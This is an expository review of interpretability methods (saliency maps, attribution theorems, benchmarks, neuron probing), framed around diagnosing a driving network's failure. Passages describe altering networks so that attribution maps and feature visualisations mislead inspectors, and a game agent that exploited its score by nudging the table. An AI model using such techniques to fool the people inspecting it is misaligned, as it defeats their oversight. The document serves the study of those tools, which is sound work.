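Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every score. This multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The gradients of the scores do not:

$$\nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

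Suppose a network gives "brake" a score of 2 and "keep going" a score of 1, and is then altered to add 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel to both scores. If that brightness is 0.5, the scores become 52 and 51. The probability of braking is still 73%, but the brightest spot on the gradient map of the "brake" score is now probably the top left corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM. After a similar alteration to a trained image classifier, maps of the raw scores kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps of the probabilities didn't change.

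The altered map is still faithful to the raw score, which the corner does control, but it is a mistake to treat that score as the decision. Using probabilities instead has a drawback, because they also depend on the scores of other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient of the loss, which is also unaffected by the shift, is close to zero when the network is very confident. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can also change its gradient enormously while hardly changing the loss.

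The choice between explaining probabilities and raw scores also affects how methods compare. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a planted response to a known pattern, so researchers have a better idea of what a map should show. Grad-CAM and related methods did better when they explained probabilities, while integrated gradients and similar methods did better with raw scores.

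The argument applies to a planner that picks the path with the highest score. Adding the same function $g$ to every path's score leaves the choice unchanged but can alter the map of any single score. A map of the difference between two paths' scores doesn't change, because $g$ cancels. The argument doesn't apply to a network like DAVE-2, whose only output is a steering value, because adding anything to that value would change the steering.

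The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that the raw scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They trained versions of one classifier in which this implicit model was stronger or weaker, then tested each version's gradients by removing the pixels those gradients ranked as least important. Gradients from the versions with a stronger implicit model did best. They were even better than the original network's own gradients at identifying which pixels were unimportant to that network. A map can therefore do well on a removal test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain.

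A constant shift of the input can also change a saliency map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions, one from pixel values between 0 and 1 and the other from values between −1 and 0. Their plain gradient maps are the same, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives different maps, because zero is black in the first network's input and white in the second's. The difference disappears when both use a black image as the baseline.

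### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, which may now be an average over several inputs. A method is linear here if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

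The theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide how the output responds when one feature changes by at most $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond this small range, and the baseline includes some of them.
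- The network could be any function that follows one of the candidate behaviours within the range and consists of straight pieces outside it. Networks of moderate size whose neurons set negative values to zero can represent such functions.

Let the specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the second, each for the least favourable network. Then for any rule that uses only the attribution,

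$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Three invented networks illustrate the proof. Each computes braking force from one number, the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. That number is 1 for the current input and 0 for the baseline.

| Network | Force at 0 | Force at 0.8 | Force at 1 | Force at 1.2 |
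|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the braking force when the evidence is 1 minus the force when it is 0, which is 1 for all three networks. But slightly stronger evidence would make the first network brake harder and the third brake less, and would not affect the second. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the current input and then change the function further away until the attribution takes any desired value. Linearity extends this to networks with many inputs, because if the output depends on only one of them, that input must get the same attribution as it would if it were the only input.

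In this example, integrated gradients correctly compares the input with the baseline. The error is reading the result as a prediction about small changes. If the baseline is the same street without the pedestrian, the attributions of her pixels add up to exactly the difference she made to the output. But running the network once with her and once without her gives the same number.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain than ones built to defeat the method, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of very simple random functions, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the effects with what the attributions suggested.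 Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. However, each image feature was a single pixel, and engineers usually want to know about something larger, such as a whole pedestrian. The image results therefore don't settle how well maps identify important regions.

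The theorem leaves several options open. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and most methods are correct when the network is linear. For larger changes, the engineer can run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature, and the engineer wants to detect any response of at least $\varepsilon$ to a change of at most $\delta$. With $n$ random tries, the guaranteed probability of detecting it is

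$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five tries are enough for 92%. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels that can all change at once. Repeated runs are therefore practical for testing a few specific changes, such as brightening the pedestrian's coat, but not for searching every combination of pixels.

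### Attribution benchmarks in 2026

Most of the experiments above used convolutional networks, but many current vision systems are transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and on seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 photographs. One of its scores, the Pointing Game, is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel scores about 0.61, because the objects are large and mostly central.

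| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Grad-CAM was the best of these methods on three of four networks and worse than picking a pixel at random on the other. When the methods were ranked on each of the eight networks, the average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35. Good performance on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a driving network built from transformers.

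These scores measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether it is faithful to the network. If a network recognises skiing by the snow, a faithful map should highlight the snow and would therefore score lower. Scoring against a box is also lenient. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B, but only 51% of its map's total brightness lies within the object's exact outline.

Faithfulness Correlation is meant to measure faithfulness directly, by altering random sets of pixels and correlating the change in the output with the attributions of those pixels. For every combination of method and network, the average score was between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) examined 14 existing methods on 10 architectures and called the score indistinguishable from noise. This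 is hardly independent confirmation, since the two papers share a lead author and report the same range of scores and most of the same Pointing Game results.

The settings of the score probably explain much of this. Each correlation came from only 20 sets of 224 pixels, and each set covered less than half a percent of an image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically vary by about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, almost exactly as much as the scores varied between images. Altering so few scattered pixels may have changed the output too little for any map to predict the change. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and note that they used a single random seed.

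"Indistinguishable from noise" is also slightly too strong. *HiLRP* compares averages with the variation between single images, but an average over 100 images is uncertain by only about 0.023, and one over 1,000 images by about 0.007. Some of the averages may therefore differ slightly from zero. The statistical test supports the narrower conclusion that the score did not consistently favour any method, but it doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful.

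In layer-wise relevance propagation, the relevance should add up to the score it explains. The same paper reports that when the researchers applied an existing version for transformers to five newer architectures, the relevance added up to zero on four and to about three times the score on the fifth. These maps still scored 0.80 to 0.98 on the Pointing Game, so a localisation test would not have revealed the problem. The paper's own method does better, but its relevance at the pixels still added up to only 13% to 77% of the score.

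### How the removal method changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed parts. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They progressively removed patches from each scan, starting with those that a map ranked highest, and recorded the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence across the removal steps, so lower numbers are better. Attention masking prevents the network from attending to the removed patches, without replacing them.

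| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all four methods look about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all four are clearly better than random. The black patches were far darker than anything in a normal scan, so they probably ruined the prediction almost at once, wherever they were placed. The 0.355 is consistent with this, because it is close to the one third that a network guessing among three classes would average. An engineer who tested only with black patches might have rejected maps that do identify influential regions.

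Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods in every test. Their order varied between tests, but the differences between them were within the margin of error. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly. The comparison is still meaningful because a map can be faithful to a wrong decision, but the ranking may be different for a better network.

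Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining one chosen class, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. The last layer's attention weights, also independent of class, scored a better 0.407. If an engineer tested a driving network by removing patches and recording only the planned speed, a similar bias could favour Grad-CAM over attention rollout, because Grad-CAM can explain speed alone.

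## Whether saliency maps help people find the cause of a failure

A faithful map may still not help people work out why a system failed. Some of the most encouraging evidence that maps can help comes from Greydanus and colleagues, who applied their blur-based maps to networks that played three Atari games badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. The maps of several partly trained networks highlighted the corridors, which look different once the player has eaten the dots, but not the player's figure or the ghosts. In one published frame, the map does not highlight a red ghost.

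This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found that the network received zero reward when a ghost caught it. Being caught costs a life and therefore later points, but they concluded that this signal was too sparse for the network to learn from. The maps of the other two games also suggested that the network was distracted. In Frostbite, it responded to the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform it had to jump to next. In the racing game Enduro, it responded to distant mountains instead of a nearby car.

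The Ms. Pac-Man explanation suggests a repair, such as adding a penalty for being caught. Greydanus and colleagues don't report retraining a network with that penalty, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Someone who only watched the player run into ghosts might also have thought to check the reward.

### What a dark ghost can mean

If the map leaves a ghost dark, the network may have failed to detect it. But the network may also have detected the ghost and ignored it, or the map may have missed the ghost's influence because the network remembered it or the blur removed too little. The zero reward for being caught doesn't help to decide whether the network missed the ghost or ignored it, because without an obvious penalty, training does little to teach the network either to detect ghosts or to avoid them.

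A second map, which Greydanus and colleagues compute for the network's estimate of its future score, could have helped. The network makes this estimate from the same last hidden layer it uses to choose actions. If the ghost had stood out on the score map, the network must have detected it, and the fault would lie in how it chose actions. If the ghost had been dark on both maps, it would still be unclear whether the network had detected it. The published Ms. Pac-Man picture shows only the map for actions.

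In Pong, the researchers interpreted a similar gap in nearly the opposite way. As the ball approached, the map of a network that won more than 95% of its games showed little besides the network's own paddle. The ball was dark, and they concluded that the network didn't need to watch it because its movements were predictable. They had taken a dark ghost as a sign that the network was failing to look. Both readings may be right, but they rest on how well the networks played, not on any difference between the maps.

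Researchers who study driving face the same ambiguity. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which presents a driving network with built-in attention maps, lists scenes in which the network seemed to pay too little attention to an important cue, for example when it should have looked both ways before a right turn. The paper notes that the map may have failed to explain the situation correctly. In *TuringPAI*, the person at the front left stands out more for one version of the model. The paper says only that this difference "may indicate an additional visual cue" and does not test it with an experiment.

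### Explanations that nobody tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often researchers check such readings in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for game-playing networks. Eleven used maps as evidence about a network's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the network had learned, not just descriptions of where it was "looking". Only three had further experimental support. For one, the support was only more maps from additional runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers had changed the picture, for instance by adding an object.

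Some claims are so vague that no experiment could refute them. One of them holds that a network noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask researchers to put their claims into a fixed form instead:

$$\{X\}\text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{B\}$$

In these claims, $X$ is something in the picture, $R$ is what the network has supposedly learned to recognise or use, and $B$ is observable behaviour. Three such claims were tested in ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Unlike blurring pixels, moving an object produces a picture that could occur in the game.

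The first claim concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong networks often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the network has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlight on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, separately, mirroring the scene. Neither change restored the original pattern.

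The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was. This rules out the claim that the network treats all tunnels alike, but the network may still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The researchers also compared only the maps, not where the network then sent the ball.

For the second claim they used Amidar, in which the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, the network could have been using the score to tell how far along its usual route it was. The researchers falsified the displayed score in four ways:

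- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The network's reward changed in every case, typically because it lost its life early, so it did depend on the score in some way. But the strength of the highlight followed nearly the same course whatever the researchers did. The correlations between the change in highlight and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. A bright highlight on the score therefore did not indicate how much a false score would harm the network's performance.

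The third claim was that the network attends more to enemies as they come closer. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression themselves by watching saliency maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, the tendency was statistically significant for only one of the five enemies, and another showed the opposite. When they moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were practically zero. They concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and can't explain behaviour on their own.

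### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether it shows up in the maps. In three games, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the action an expert network was most likely to take. They trained one group of networks to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control group with random values in the same place. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their maps clearly differed in all three games.

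The maps also helped people who weren't experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of both kinds of network playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The number who correctly judged that the control network had the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students identified the hint pixels as the main information the faulty network used. Their task was easier than most engineers' because they could compare the faulty network with a sound one, and the hints lay outside the area of play.

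Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 methods on a wider range of faults. To create a fault in the data, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only the background, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that comparison is lenient because the second map is partly made from the method's own map of the empty background.

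Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared the maps of a mislabelled picture with those from a network trained on the same picture with its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. High similarity is understandable, because a network that has learned to label a certain dog as a bird may still use the part of the picture that shows the dog.

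The researchers introduced a fault into the network itself by replacing some of its weights with random ones, much as in the earlier sanity checks, and several methods again produced nearly unchanged maps. To create a fault in the test inputs, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects, such as handwritten digits. The plain gradient maps from the digit network looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with a similarity of 0.70, but the pixel scores in the two sets of maps had almost no relation in rank order, with a correlation of only 0.001.

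In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. They saw pictures, the network's answers and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the network was sound, and 1, 2 and 1 when it had been trained on wrong labels. However, the testers mostly said they rejected the wrongly trained network because of its answers, not its maps. Wrong answers were also why they rejected the network with random weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. An engineer investigating a failure already knows that the output was wrong, so recognising a faulty network by its wrong answers does little to help with diagnosis.

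The maps mattered much only for the network that relied on the background. Most testers said that its maps did not highlight what they expected, and the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but some testers still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can easily see when a dog is labeled with the wrong breed, and might rely more on maps in a field they know less about.

### A shortcut that nobody suspects

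In those experiments, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't. They added a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as using the shortcut only if adding the cue to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time. The sound networks they used for comparison switched less than 10% of the time.

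When the researchers knew about the tag and examined pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it. But the maps of networks that worked properly highlighted it too. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Pictures | Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | used the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
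| Hand X-rays | sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | used the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | sound | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog photographs | used the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs | sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The differences are mostly small. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the non-faulty network's maps matched the ideal map better than the faulty network's maps did. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could easily blame a shortcut that the network didn't use. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

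To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on pictures without it. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert the user. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so most of these maps did differ. A better reason for their conclusion is that an engineer normally has just one network, with no second network's maps to compare, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

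They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate networks in the same way as in the earlier study. Some were warned about possible shortcuts and others weren't. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines. A third saw the most influential training examples, and a control group saw only the network's answers. These are the median ratings:

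| Shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut network one point lower than the control group did, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. But their median rating was 3, which meant undecided. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results tended to reject the network.

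### How researchers found the horse tag

Other researchers have nevertheless used maps to discover shortcuts that nobody had suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) names models that use such shortcuts after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. The researchers examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its relevance maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

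This is consistent with the results of Adebayo and colleagues. The tag was visible and always in much the same place, and the researchers looked at pictures that contained it. They could also compare the classifier with a neural network whose maps highlighted the horse and rider and whose answers hardly changed without the tag. Most importantly, they cut and pasted the tag, which would have shown that the classifier used it even if the map had been misleading.

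The researchers inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing that the network used the padding around aeroplane photographs as a shortcut. The network needs square images, so the software had padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They found the shortcut only with SpRAy, a method that computes a map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps. When they then changed the padding, it strongly affected the network's answers. For horses, SpRAy found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A person still has to interpret the groups, but four groups are easier to look through than thousands of maps.

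Saliency maps also led the researchers to an odd strategy in the game Video Pinball. As training went on, the maps stopped highlighting the flippers, the levers a player uses to hit the ball. This change was informative because the researchers could check it against the recorded games. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch, and it never used the flippers.

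### Predicting failures from maps

Software can also use saliency maps without anyone looking at them. Mohseni and colleagues trained a network to predict PilotNet's steering errors from its maps. They report that on turns of medium sharpness, the network caught 56% of large errors from maps and 51% from camera images. They deliberately trained PilotNet poorly to get enough errors to learn from, so the results may not carry over to a well-trained steering network. ThirdEye, a later method described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), needs no examples of failures. It gives each attention map a suspiciousness score based on the map's average brightness or on the error of a second network trained to reproduce maps.

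Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, extended the idea to three modern planners with six cameras each. They start from the assumption that a plan is fragile if it depends on very little of what the cameras show. One of their measures is the entropy of the map,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the map's total at pixel $i$. If the map spreads evenly over 100 pixels, $H$ is about 4.6, and if it is all on one pixel, $H$ is 0. The second measure is how far the map spreads within each camera's image, and the third is how unequally it divides between cameras.

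Together, the three measures predicted whether a planned path would lead to a collision, with an AUROC of about 0.77 for each planner. A randomly chosen colliding plan therefore had about a 77% chance of receiving a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was almost the same on scenes not used to fit the scores. The number and arrangement of objects in the scene gave AUROCs of only 0.61, 0.55 and 0.64, so the maps added predictive information. Flagging the tenth of new frames with the highest risk scores caught about 40% of the tenth with the largest planning errors.

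An engineer can use these scores to choose which frames to examine, but not to work out what went wrong in them. A map may also be concentrated when the car is rightly braking for one pedestrian. The best single measure differed between planners, and a simpler way of computing maps reduced the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.73. The tests were open-loop, and computing one map took about 3 to 21 minutes, far too slow for use on the road. Activations may be a more practical source of warnings. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read them directly in closed-loop tests and reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 for failures within the next two seconds, though on a different benchmark.

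### Following attention through training

Beylier and colleagues used their relevance totals for each object to make testable predictions. They computed the totals on the same 50 frames at many points during training, so any change in an object's share had to come from the network's weights. They did this in Breakout for four training algorithms, with ten networks for each. By the end of training, bricks received about 60% of the relevance in networks trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20% with A2C and PPO, even though QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

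If the maps correctly showed how much the networks relied on the bricks, changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN networks more than the others. The researchers changed the bricks' colour, and during training the DQN and QR-DQN networks lost almost all their points while the others played as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the surrounding wall affected none of them. This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the maps led to a prediction that could have failed, and the second colour change served as a control.

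They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The networks still gave this ball some relevance, and in 100 staged trials they sometimes went for it instead of the useful ball. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change which ball the networks tended to go for.

Another of their tests, in which a simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, is less conclusive. The networks controlling the arm relied more on the sensed position of its joints than on vision. The buttons were always in the same place, so the researchers suspected that the networks had memorised the movements. New networks trained with moving buttons relied more on the buttons in the image but performed far worse. Moving the buttons for the original networks would have tested the suspicion directly. The method also requires someone to define the objects in advance, and a distance or a speed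 is hard to label as a set of pixels.

### What a map could tell the engineer about the car at dusk

Suppose the engineer computes maps of the planned speed for the seconds before the car failed to slow for the pedestrian.

- A map can suggest where the network found something that mattered, but not what it found there. If the map highlights the back of a car further ahead, the network may be responding to its brake lights, its outline or its growing size. The engineer can switch off the brake lights in the image and leave the rest of the car unchanged. If the planned speed rises, the lights mattered.

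- If the pedestrian is dark on the map, this is a reason to examine how the network handles her, but it doesn't show that the network failed to detect her. The engineer could give her a bright coat and run the same frames again. If the car now plans to slow down, it can respond to a person in that position, and the dark coat made the difference. If it still doesn't, the network may be ignoring her or may not detect her even in a bright coat, and the engineer has to look at the activations.

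- Colour and lighting are easy to miss because a map shows places. Dusk changes every pixel, so no single region stands for it, just as no method reliably revealed the blurred backgrounds. The viewer may also see colours that the network never received. Greydanus and colleagues converted every frame to greyscale, so the red ghost was only a shade of grey to their network. Brightening the whole frame would test the effect of the light, and changing a single object's hue without its brightness would test the effect of colour.

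- A map can't show whether a fault came from the data or the architecture. Highlighted brake lights would look the same whether the recordings contained too few pedestrians, the image resolution was too low to show them, or this particular random seed happened to favour the easier cue. The map does tell the engineer what to count in the recordings, for example how often drivers braked at dusk with no brake lights ahead. Separating these causes still requires retraining.

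## Reading neurons and probing activations

If a saliency map doesn't highlight the pedestrian, the engineer can check whether the network's activations represent her. An activation is only a number, so the engineer has to find out what it stands for. The engineer can collect the recorded inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, compute an artificial image that activates it, or train a probe to read a chosen quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, from many activations at once.

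### Inputs that excite a neuron

To list the inputs, an engineer runs the network on several thousand frames and looks at those with the highest activation. In a convolutional layer, the engineer can also cut out the patch of the frame where the response was strongest. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The network sees one frame at a time, and a small square in the top left corner shows the figure's horizontal speed as a shade of grey. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found detectors for coins, saws and enemies moving left. Each was a weighted combination of pattern detectors in which one usually dominated.

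Such a list leaves out anything that activates the neuron more weakly. When Hilton and colleagues made a separate list for each position on the screen, they found that the coin detector also responded to the speed square when it was white, the color that shows the figure is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers could use position to distinguish coins from the square.

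### Images made to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels $x$ to increase the neuron's activation $a(x)$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. The method can produce recognisable pictures for networks that classify photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which works on game frames but behaves unpredictably on other images.

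A recognisable picture can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered an image classifier so that its visualisations showed something unrelated to its behaviour. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during visualisation. With a large constant $k$, their new unit computes

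$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big)$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so $A = F$, and the second is zero during visualisation, so $A = D$. The visualisation therefore shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

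A test on an unaltered network matters more than one on a network changed to mislead, because engineers are unlikely to tamper with their own car's network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by real photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated things, so the visualisation had activated the output unit by a largely different route. They also prove that one can infer almost nothing about a function's value elsewhere from where it is highest, unless one already knows a lot about the function. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

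### Why one neuron responds to several things

A layer can store more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity a pattern of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Researchers call this superposition. Here is an invented example with three quantities and two neurons:

| In the frame | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| Brake lights | 0 | 1 |
| Wet road | 1 | 1 |

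Neuron 1 responds to pedestrians and wet roads, and neuron 2 responds to brake lights and wet roads, so neither can be named after a single thing. Together they still identify each thing as long as only one is present. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives 1 for the pedestrian, −1 for the brake lights and 0 for the wet road. But if a pedestrian and brake lights appear together, both neurons have an activation of 1, the same as for a wet road. Such confusions can persist through training if the combination is rare.

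Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to name single neurons in a robot policy. They kept a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if it was true almost every time the neuron was strongly active, including in new episodes. No name for a single neuron passed this test, but names for many combinations of neurons found by a sparse autoencoder did. The list of possible names covered only robot tasks, so a neuron could have had a meaning that wasn't on the list.

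### A coin detector in a network that runs past coins

The CoinRun network outputs an action and a value, which estimates its chance of completing the level. Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the activations to measure how much each detector raised or lowered the value. The value jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin detector. They also used this analysis to explain several of the network's rare failures, including one in which a saw was briefly hidden behind an enemy.

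They then checked their labels by editing the weights. If $v$ is the direction of the saw detector in the activations, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction before the next layer can use it. The share of levels that the network failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. The network had therefore used this detector to avoid saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the unedited network, it hit them in 32.20% of levels, so it must also have had other ways of detecting them.

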